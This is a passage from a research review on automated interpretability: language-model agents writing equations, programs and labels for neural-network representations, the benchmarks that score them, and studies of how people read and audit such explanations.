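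The difference in cost is much more certain than the differences in accuracy, because scores varied widely from one equation to the next. If we treat the results for each arrangement as independent samples, the controller's lead over PySR alone is only about one standard error, and its lead over the equation author is just under two. The controller and the decider scored almost the same. Xie and colleagues argue that language models should not decide which equations survive, but their evidence comes mainly from seven harder formulas, including one for an oscillator on which the decider did surprisingly badly.

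Of the same seven formulas, the language models were nearly perfect on those with standard scientific forms and failed on unusual ones for bacterial growth and the stretching of materials. Xie and colleagues attribute this to recall of familiar formulas. An explainer model that relied on recall in the same way would do well on a clock circle, but it might also write the equation of a circle for Llama's weekdays, where the evidence favours seven separate points.

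Steering is risky because the search cannot find a formula whose components the controller has ruled out. If an explainer leaves out sines and cosines, for example, the search cannot produce the clock circle. The researchers scored predictions, so a high score does not mean that the search found the original formula. They chose this measure because different formulas can make almost the same predictions. That ambiguity matters less to an engineer than to someone who wants to know what a network computes.

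The controller also produced a formula for how many charging cycles a lithium-ion battery will last:

log₁₀(cycles) = 3.208 − 9.535d + 4.475|0.0411 − d|

Here d measures how far the battery's discharge curve shifted between the 10th and the 100th cycle. The formula predicts that a battery with d = 0.1 will last about 330 cycles. On 40 batteries that the search had not used, the formula had an R² of 0.83. But people had already reduced the raw curves to a short list of statistics, and the language model chose its variable from that list.

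### Agents that search for formulas

By late 2026, general coding agents could organise all four jobs. *AUTOMODEL*, by Virgolin, Desmond and colleagues (2026), is a set of written instructions for agents such as Claude Code. The agent first agrees with a researcher on the data, the score and the final check, and then fits a simple model for comparison. It then runs several copies of itself to try different changes to the formula, and re-evaluates the best ones before the final check.

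In one case study, Claude Code looked for a formula for how common galaxies of different masses are. An exhaustive search had already tried every formula with up to about ten parts, but the best formulas in the literature had more than twenty. The agents worked in three rounds, with four agents making four changes each. Their best formula was

φ = x^θ₄ · (θ₀ + θ₁^(x^θ₂) + θ₅θ₆^x)^θ₃,

where x is the mass and the θs are fitted constants. The power of x at the front handles the lightest galaxies, and the last term in the brackets handles the heaviest. The formula is shorter than the best one in the literature and fits better. Its description length, which counts both size and error, is lower by 36.5 nats on one dataset and 15.7 on the other.

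These margins need some caution because the two datasets are different measurements of the same survey, and the agents searched using all the data, relying on a complexity penalty to prevent overfitting. Refitting the older formula with the same software would also narrow the gap by 14 nats on one dataset. Virgolin and colleagues do not claim that agents do better than dedicated search programs. The division of labour, in which agents proposed forms and numerical optimisers fitted them, is encouraging for explaining networks.

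Surfaces are harder than single curves. *SURFACEBENCH* (Kabra, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven search methods on points from 183 surfaces with known equations. Methods that use language models recovered the exact equation 4% of the time, compared with 6% for the other methods. The language-model methods were good at proposing plausible forms but poor at setting constants and at handling the several linked equations that make up a parametric surface. To stop models from reproducing textbook formulas, the researchers made the surfaces unusual by nesting functions inside one another, for example by turning sin(x) into sin(x² + y²), so a plain sphere or helix should be easier.

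Kabra and colleagues also compare shapes directly, because many equations can correctly describe the same sphere. Their Chamfer distance takes points from both surfaces and averages the squared distance from each point to the nearest one on the other surface. This measure would need to be changed for use on representations, because it ignores which value belongs to which point. For example, a circle with the hours in random order has a Chamfer distance of zero from one with the hours in the right order.

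### Good predictions from the wrong program

An explainer can write a program that predicts almost perfectly and still gets the mechanism wrong. Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, showed this with a simulated zebrafish larva whose nervous system they knew completely. The fish turns and swims in response to moving stripes. The researchers recorded 36 neural units in four visual conditions and kept one condition for a final test. They used a search built on Gemini 3 Flash to write programs that predict the units' activity 256 steps ahead.

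With no further guidance, the search found a program whose error was almost ten times smaller than that of standard forecasting methods, but its error rose sharply on the fourth condition. The program tracked the fish with 256 hidden variables that matched nothing in the circuit. Its units responded mostly to each other, whereas the real units respond to signals from an earlier group. The program also oscillated when the researchers pushed the simulated activity to an extreme and let it settle, while the real circuit did not.

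They then ran the search again with a wiring diagram, which showed which units connect, but not how strongly or whether each connection excites or inhibits. The new program was much more accurate on the fourth condition. It recovered the signs and relative strengths of the connections, with an error more than 30 times smaller than before, and its error in the settling test was more than five times smaller. Some of this improvement came directly from the diagram, which ruled out the false connections within the later group, but the signs and strengths did not come from it.

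The problem appeared only under a new visual condition, because the ordinary held-out data came from the same three conditions as the training data. The fitted helix for character counts in Llama failed similarly when Todd and colleagues doubled the length of the lines. An explainer could always have the full wiring of an artificial network. However, the network's individual units are often not the right parts to name, whereas the simulated fish has units with known roles.

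A correct model can predict poorly if it is missing an input. When Lueckmann and colleagues ran the true circuit without its visual signals, its predictions were worse than a simple average of recent activity. An explainer that omits some of a network's inputs could likewise reject a correct equation.

### Agents as circuit explainers

Several groups have tested agents on trained or partly trained networks, but they asked the agents for explanations in prose. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, June 2026) used 84 small transformers that implement known RASP programs. An agent inspects one component at a time, proposes what it does, and writes code to test this by intervention. It then gives the component one of five tags, such as "aggregator", and describes its role. After that, it describes what the whole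 network does. The last row of the table comes from a separate trial on ten components that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tags | 74% | 79% | 76% |
| Description quality (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Correct account of the task | 63% | 75% | 83% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% |
| Llama components fully correct | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

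The tag scores overstate the agents' ability, because an agent could score 44% by tagging every component as a "mapper". Gemini gave the best accounts of the small networks but by far the worst accounts of Llama, where it often mistook components that only correlated with the answer for components that helped produce it.

The agents' ideas usually followed from their observations, and most failures came later, when the agents had to test those ideas. GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments, but nearly half its code crashed. Claude's code usually ran, but its experiments often tested only part of the claim.

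Khan and colleagues also ran Claude Code on 31 of the networks without prescribing a procedure. It identified the task as often as their own agent did, although it intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In four cases it worked out the task from the sample inputs and outputs without loading the network. A score for the final answer does not distinguish these guesses from explanations of the mechanism. The benchmark could distinguish them more easily if answers had to be written as code, since the correct answer to every problem is already a runnable program.

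Evaluation is even harder when the reference answers come from published research. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) compared accounts of six circuits by an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 with those by human experts. The agent ran about 14 experiments or other checks per component, yet it did no better than the same model given a fixed set of results and a single attempt.

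One pitfall was that the experts were not always right. They had described one attention head as attending to the previous token, but in 150 samples of ordinary text that token got the most attention only 42% of the time. Another pitfall was that the agent could answer from memory. One of the circuits completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and Claude could list that circuit's heads and their roles without running any experiments. To test how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed scrambled values into the experimental results. The agent's accuracy fell substantially once scrambled values made up more than 70% of the mix, so it was also using the evidence.

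One proposed check needs no answer key. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the network's output. The experts' groupings of heads did well on this check. The agent's groupings did better than random ones but usually worse than the experts'. The check tests only which heads belong together, so a wrong description of a correct group would pass.

In a third study, *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) had an agent revise the labels of SAE features up to four times. In one example, the agent replaced a label about technology and troubleshooting with one that correctly mentioned informal French. A revised label won for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But the design of the comparison favoured the agent, because the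 original label had to beat every revision. If the original and four revisions were equally good, a revision would win 80% of the time by chance. The measures that picked the winner had also guided the revisions. Some of the revised labels are clearly better, but these percentages are poor evidence that most are.

### Can models read the plots?

An explainer might also work from pictures, such as a tuning curve or a projection. The most relevant current evidence is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), which tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. The five best models answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Across all the models, 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. The most common cause, at 31%, was misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, and reading a curve consists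 almost entirely of such judgments.

The models were also inconsistent. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and Kelly and colleagues estimated the share of groups in which a model would get all four variants right four times in a row. For visual questions, the estimates were 90% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 62% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 42% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Switching Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort raised its score on this measure from 55% to 98% for mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% for visual ones.

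These figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary plots, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models got wrong. Only 28 of the questions are about charts. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found that models were consistently weak on a larger set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, but it also covers perception in general. Nobody seems to have tested whether current models can tell a ring from a horseshoe in a scatter plot, or read the width of a tuning curve.

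A second model may not catch the first one's mistakes. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models on intuitive visual tasks and attributed 53% to perception and 5% to reasoning. When at least five models failed the same task, typically 80% of those models failed for the same reason.

An explainer model rarely needs to see a plot. A tuning curve for 150 character counts is a list of 150 numbers, and a few lines of code can find its peak and width. Code can also check whether a ring seen in a projection closes in the full space. A plot may still suggest a shape that nobody thought to calculate. Researchers could easily compare plots and numbers as inputs on curves whose equations are known.

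### No test on a real manifold

No published test appears to have had a language model write an equation for a representation manifold in a trained network and scored the result. The nearest case with real data is from neuroscience. In *Characterizing neuronal population geometry with AI equation discovery*, a preprint from November 2025, language models evolved short programs to describe how neurons in the visual cortex respond to stripes at different angles. The resulting equation fitted the responses of single neurons better than earlier equations did. It also correctly predicted that the neurons' joint activity occupies many dimensions, although the search had not selected for this. According to *AI-Discovered Tuning Equations Explain High-Dimensional Population Codes*, a conference abstract from 2026, the usual smooth curves wrongly predict that the activity occupies only a few dimensions.

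The new equation has a sharp peak where the old ones have a rounded one. Suppose many neurons have the same tuning curve, shifted by different amounts around a ring. Their joint activity is a sum of waves, and the variance of the n-th wave is proportional to the square of that wave's strength in the tuning curve. For a rounded bell curve with a width of one radian, the strength is proportional to e^(−n²/2), so the fifth wave has less than a ten-billionth of the variance of the first. For a curve that falls off exponentially on both sides of a sharp peak, the strength is proportional to 1/(1 + n²), so the fifth wave has 0.6% of the variance of the first. Plots of the two curves can look much alike, and the label "responds to stripes at 40°" fits both.

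A similar test on a language model's representations could start with transformers that have a known curve built in, the way Sun and Toneva built in known algorithms. The explainer would get activations and texts but not the name of the quantity the curve represents. Researchers could then score the four jobs separately. They could supply the right variable to test whether the explainer finds the form, or supply the form and leave only the constants to find. For the last job, they could test whether it rejects a formula that fits the activations but that the network does not use.

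Well-known manifolds would make poor test cases. The helix in GPT-J and the circle of weekdays are both described in published papers, so a model could write down either formula without using the activations. Khan and colleagues left a famous circuit out of their benchmark for this reason. A simple control would be to shuffle the labels, so that the activations for Monday might be labeled "Thursday". An explainer that still places the days in calendar order around a circle is relying on memorized results instead of the activations.

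## Studies of people reading and checking explanations

Researchers can score an equation or a program by running it and comparing its output with the network's, but they need human readers to find out whether people can use it. Few interpretability studies have recruited any, so much of the evidence comes from related tasks, such as reading charts, algebra and ordinary software.

### A notation for features

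Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, made the nearest thing to a direct comparison between prose and a formal notation. A regular expression, or regex, is a pattern that programmers use to search text. A semantic regex also covers meanings. It has three basic elements: a "symbol" matches an exact string, a "lexeme" matches a word in all its forms, and a "field" matches anything in a category. Writers can combine these elements or restrict them to a context. For example,

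`[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]`

describes a feature that is active on a time followed by "p.m.", and

`@{:context politics:}([:field color:])`

matches "blue" in "a blue state" but not in "blue skies".

GPT-4o mini described SAE features from GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 in this notation and with two standard prose methods, one of which gives longer descriptions. GPT-4o mini then judged how well each description matched the feature. In the table, the description lengths cover both models, and the other results are for GPT-2 only.

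| | Notation | Longer prose | Shorter prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at telling active from inactive texts | 81% | 86% | 79% |
| Match with the text the model writes when the feature is strengthened | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Median length in characters | 41 | 139 | 55 |
| Identical description on repeat runs | 33.6% | 0% | 12.2% |

Boggust and colleagues conclude that the notation is as accurate as prose. That conclusion is fair for the first row, where the notation falls between the two prose methods, but slightly overstated for the second. GPT-4o mini learned the notation from a short description in its prompt, so a model trained on the notation might do better. The notation is more consistent partly because it is shorter, which leaves fewer ways for it to vary. This consistency is still useful to anyone searching a model for features with the same function.

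They then gave descriptions of 12 GPT-2 features to 24 AI experts from their own organisation. Each expert saw three features described in prose and three others in the notation. For each feature, the expert wrote three phrases that should activate it and one near miss that should not. The score was the feature's highest activation on the three phrases minus its activation on the near miss. On 9 of the 12 features, the experts did at least as well with the notation as with prose.

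The notation helped most when the prose contained distracting details. Everyone who read the "p.m." regex above included "p.m." in their phrases, but one reader of the prose version thought it meant any time in the evening and left "p.m." out. The study is small, though. If the formats were equally good and never tied, the notation would do better on at least nine of twelve features about 7% of the time by chance. The researchers also chose only features with accurate descriptions in both formats, so the study doesn't show whether readers would notice an inaccurate description.

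Prose did clearly better on two features, one of which was for days of the week. The regex `[:field days of the week:]` led many people to write a single word, such as "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly. The prose description, "days of the week indicating specific events", prompted longer phrases that activated it more. Neither description includes the order of the days or the ring on which GPT-2 arranges them.

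Semantic regexes cannot express a continuous quantity, because each element either matches a piece of text or does not. In the invented clock network, the afternoon feature has an activation of 1.5 at 15:00 and 0.62 at noon, and a semantic regex cannot show that difference. Someone could write "times between 11:00 and 19:00" inside a field, but that is ordinary prose, and it still omits how strongly the feature activates at each time. Boggust and colleagues expect the language to gain new elements, which could include numerical ones.

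### The case for words

People can often use prose descriptions to predict when a feature will be active. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), three annotators read descriptions of features and picked which of two similar texts would activate each one. With the best method's descriptions, they were right 43.67 times out of 50 on average, compared with 25 for guessing. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts judged whether features of a medical search model would be active on 30 passages. Their averaged answers were right for 27 of them. The researchers had drawn the features from the 60 with the best automatic scores, so this result shows how useful good descriptions can be, but not typical ones. Both tests are also lenient because people only had to choose between a few answers.

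The strongest evidence for verbal explanations comes from the macaque visual cortex. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) studied 438 neurons in V1, the first visual area, and 205 in V4, a later area. They used "digital twins", which are neural networks trained to predict how each neuron responds to any image. For each neuron, they ran 1.2 million photographs through its twin and took the 15 that activated it most. Gemini 3.0 Pro captioned these images in detail and condensed the captions into a verbal hypothesis about what the neuron responds to. An image generator then made new pictures from the hypothesis alone, and the twin predicted the neuron's response to them.

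In both areas, the best new picture drove 96.1% of the neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural photographs, compared with 8 to 9% for random photographs. Pictures made from hypotheses about what suppresses a neuron pushed 97.6% of the tested neurons in V4 below the 5th percentile, but only 56.6% in V1, where random photographs did so for 23.5%.

One would expect words to describe V1 neurons poorly. These neurons respond to edges at a particular angle and stripes of a particular width, and neuroscientists already describe them well with a formula, the Gabor function. Lad and colleagues suggest that language may be too coarse for such properties. They also suggest that the images that suppress a given neuron may be too varied for one description to cover.

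Even the success in exciting V1 neurons depended partly on adjusting the pictures. Before scoring each one, the researchers tried different rotations, sizes and positions, and kept the version with the strongest predicted response. Angle and scale are a large part of what describes a V1 neuron, but a description like "fine parallel stripes" could pass without giving the angle, because the search would find it. The random photographs went through the same search and did far worse, so the words clearly matter, but the test is weak evidence that they convey the angle or the scale.

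No monkey saw the new pictures, and the study covers only neurons that the twins predicted well, which were 84% of those recorded in V1 and 52% in V4. The study also gave each hypothesis to an image generator rather than a person, and a person might get more or less information from the same sentence.

### Reading equations

In *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020) ran an online survey about randomly generated formulas. They advertised it in research departments and on maths forums, so the 334 responses seem to have come mostly from people comfortable with mathematics. In eight multiple-choice questions, each person had to estimate a formula's output for given inputs, pick the matching graph, or judge the formula's behaviour, such as whether it could become negative.

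The researchers multiplied the share of correct answers by the respondents' average confidence to get a readability score, then fitted an equation to it:

score = 79.1 − 0.2ℓ − 0.5o − 3.4n − 4.5c.

Here ℓ is the number of variables, constants and operations, o is the number of operations, n is the number of non-arithmetic operations such as sines and square roots, and c is the number of times one of these non-arithmetic operations directly contains another. A plus sign therefore lowers the score by 0.7 points, and a cosine lowers it by 4.1. If the cosine is applied directly to a square root, it lowers the score by 8.6, and the square root lowers it by another 4.1. The equation explains about half of the variance in the scores.

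Nearly all the equations for representation manifolds contain sines and cosines, so this result counts against their readability. One coordinate of the clock circle, 3cos(2πt/24), scores 73 if 2π/24 counts as a single constant. One coordinate of GPT-J's helix, with a straight line and seven waves, scores about 30. The second score is less reliable because the helix formula is larger than any in the survey, and its repetitive structure may make it easier to read than its length suggests. The survey tested whether people could work out what a formula does when its variables had no meaning, such as x₁, whereas a reader of the clock equation would know that t is the hour.

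### Reading curves and projections

The studies that come closest to testing how people read tuning curves use "shape plots", which show how one input affects a model's prediction. In *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024) asked people to rate 144 of these plots by how much mental effort they required. The number of peaks and troughs explained 86.4% of the variance in the average ratings.

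By this measure, the tuning curves for character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku should be easy to read, since each has essentially one hump. The curve for a feature that responds to the last digit of a year would be much harder to read, because over a century it has ten peaks with nine troughs between them. For most purposes, the phrase "years ending in 7" is a better description of such a feature. The best format may therefore differ between two features on the same manifold.

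Kruschel and colleagues measured how hard people found the plots, but not whether people drew the right conclusions from them. They also required participants to answer five screening questions about line charts correctly, and 26 of the 83 people they recruited failed.

The reader's knowledge of the method behind a projection also matters. *Model Literacy* (Xia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 47 university students on scatter plots of wine samples, some made with PCA and others with t-SNE, which keeps close neighbours together but can distort longer distances. The students answered ten questions about using each kind of plot, such as whether two marked wines were further apart than average. Students who knew more about how a method works gave more correct answers about its plots, especially for PCA, but they were not consistently faster.

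These students had axes built from known properties of wine. The axes in a projection of a language model's activations combine thousands of numbers that have no individual meaning, so a reader has to rely almost entirely on the distances between points. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers commonly interpreted the distances between clusters in projections that do not preserve them. Studies of how people use such plots are still relatively rare, according to the review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025).

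### Reading code

*When is Generated Code Difficult to Comprehend?* (2026) examined 5,027 Python files written by three coding agents and classed over 90% of the constructs in them as basic. A reader who knows some Python will rarely be stuck on the syntax, but may still struggle to follow the logic closely enough to find a mistake.

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) measured this with 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short Java program unaided and another with help from a language model. The researchers then planted errors in both, such as a number that was off by one or a reversed condition, and five errors in a third program that the participant had never seen. Participants had to find the errors by reading the code, without running it.

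| Program | Average time | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Written unaided | 2 min 3 s | 88.5% |
| Written with a language model | 2 min 33 s | 80.0% |
| Never seen before | 4 min 8 s | 66.9% |

Someone checking an explainer model's programs is in the position of the readers in the last row, who checked unseen programs. Those readers missed a third of the errors, and 12.7% of the places they marked were correct, even though they had a description of what each program was supposed to do. Nobody has such a description for an attention head. A reader might notice that a program contradicts its own comments, but could not tell from the code alone that the head does something else.

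Asking another language model for help may not make checking an explanation easier. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026), 20 students read Java code with and without Gemini. As they read, they had to press a button whenever a small motor on their shoulder or arm vibrated, which people do more slowly when their minds are busy. With Gemini, they took 11.2% longer to respond, although they did not report a higher workload. Their comprehension was no better, but most scores were close to the maximum either way, which left little room for improvement. Some students skimmed the code or read Gemini's explanation instead, and a checker who does that is relying on prose again.

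Code can also make people more confident without helping them understand. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) compared ways to support a chatbot's claims about a dataset. People rated the claims as far more accurate with code than with no support. Their scores for understanding the system were not significantly higher with code, but were higher with citations that linked each claim to the analysis behind it.

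### What nobody has tested

No published study appears to have shown people one network representation in five forms (a label, an equation, a program, a tuning curve and a projection) and tested what they could predict from each. Hayes and colleagues call their programs for attention heads human-readable, but did not test them with human readers.

Such a study would not be hard to run. Participants could answer questions such as whether a network is more likely to confuse 23:00 with 1:00 or with 19:00, and the researchers could check the answers by intervening on the network. Some participants should get explanations with a known flaw, such as a circle with the hours in the wrong order. Otherwise the study would measure how well people use correct explanations, as the study of semantic regexes did, but not whether they can reject bad ones.

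### The hours that checking takes

Even a readable format may be impractical if people have to read millions of explanations. The table below gives rough figures based on assumed minutes per item. Five minutes for a program is a little more than the readers in the Java study spent on unfamiliar code. One minute for a feature is probably optimistic, since the survey on semantic regexes allowed about ten minutes for six descriptions, including time to read the instructions and write phrases.

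| Items to check | Assumed time per item | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1,664 attention-head programs | 5 minutes | 139 hours |
| 10 million features | 1 minute | 167,000 hours |
| Random sample of 300 programs | 5 minutes | 25 hours |
| Random sample of 300 features | 1 minute | 5 hours |

One person could read all the programs, which Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for about $150, in three and a half working weeks. It might take less time, because fewer than 1,000 of them are enough to describe the heads in GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama, and those would take at most 83 hours at the same speed. But 10 million features, the size of the crosscoder dictionary in the study of Haiku, would take more than 90 people a year, if each worked 1,800 hours. Haklay and colleagues therefore consider manual evaluation impractical for automated interpretability.

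Language models can do some of this reading. In *C²R* (2026), GPT-5-mini and three human annotators used prose descriptions to predict when features would be active, and their predictions agreed 97.3% of the time. This figure may be less reassuring than it sounds, because two careless judges would also agree most of the time if most of the correct answers were "inactive". The scores that descriptions received from people and from the model correlated at only 0.74.

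### What a random audit buys

Checking a random sample takes far fewer hours. If a share p of the explanations is wrong, the probability that a random sample of 300 contains no errors is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 0.99%. So if a careful reader checks 300 random items and finds no errors, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. Five hours of reading would support the same conclusion about 10 million features as about 10,000, but 1% of 10 million is 100,000 wrong explanations. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 items with no errors. If the reader finds three errors in 300, the bound rises to about 2.6%.

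This calculation assumes that the reader never misses an error. If readers catch only 66.9% of the faulty programs, the rate for single errors in the unseen Java code, a sample of 300 with no detected errors puts an upper bound of about 1.5% on the true error rate. A second reader would probably catch a smaller share of the errors that the first one missed, because errors that one person misses are often hard for others too.

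The sample also has to come from the whole collection. Huang and colleagues drew their 300 neuron labels from the roughly 1,700 with the highest scores, out of more than 300,000, so good results would have applied only to the top 0.6%. The results were poor even for these labels, and those with higher original scores did not perform better in the audit (the correlation was −0.1).

An average can also hide a small group of explanations that are all wrong. If one feature in a thousand represents a continuous quantity, and the explanations of all these features are wrong, a random sample of 300 features would miss the whole group 74% of the time. Studies concerned with quantities should therefore sample those features separately. Readers also need to check whether an explanation describes the shape of the representation, because someone who asks only whether "time of day" is correct will accept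 it even though it omits the shape.

### What running an explanation cannot settle

A computer can run the held-out and replacement tests, and the comparisons they need, without anyone reading the equation or program being tested. Hayes and colleagues report that their programs sometimes produced structure that the real head lacks, such as a diagonal band in an attention map. A person reading the code would have no reason to suspect this error, but comparing the program's map with the real one reveals it immediately.

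A person does need to check that the variables' names match what they track, because the code's output won't reveal a mismatch. For example, renaming the variable `count` to `words` in the short program for line positions would leave the results unchanged but mislead readers.

People also have to decide what an explanation should cover. An automated test will show that the clock program crashes on times written in words only if someone has thought to include such times.

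Whether the test could have exposed a mistake is the hardest thing to judge. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a neuron responds only to "2000" but is labelled "year 2000 and 2001", so half of what the label predicts is wrong. The original scoring method used five excerpts on which the neuron was highly active and five random ones, so it could detect the error only if "2001" appeared in a random excerpt. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of this is about 0.5%. Otherwise, the label can get a perfect score. Listing the cases a label predicts and testing each one would reveal the error.

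Interventions can have the same limitation. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a feature labelled "AI self-disclaimer" in a small Qwen model. When they strengthened the feature enough, the model stopped giving disclaimers and often began to write like a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of these texts were fully coherent. A test at one typical strength could have missed this change. The standard automatic checks for broken text, which look for repeated loops and odd lengths, also detected no problems in some settings where the variety of words had fallen to a third of its normal level.
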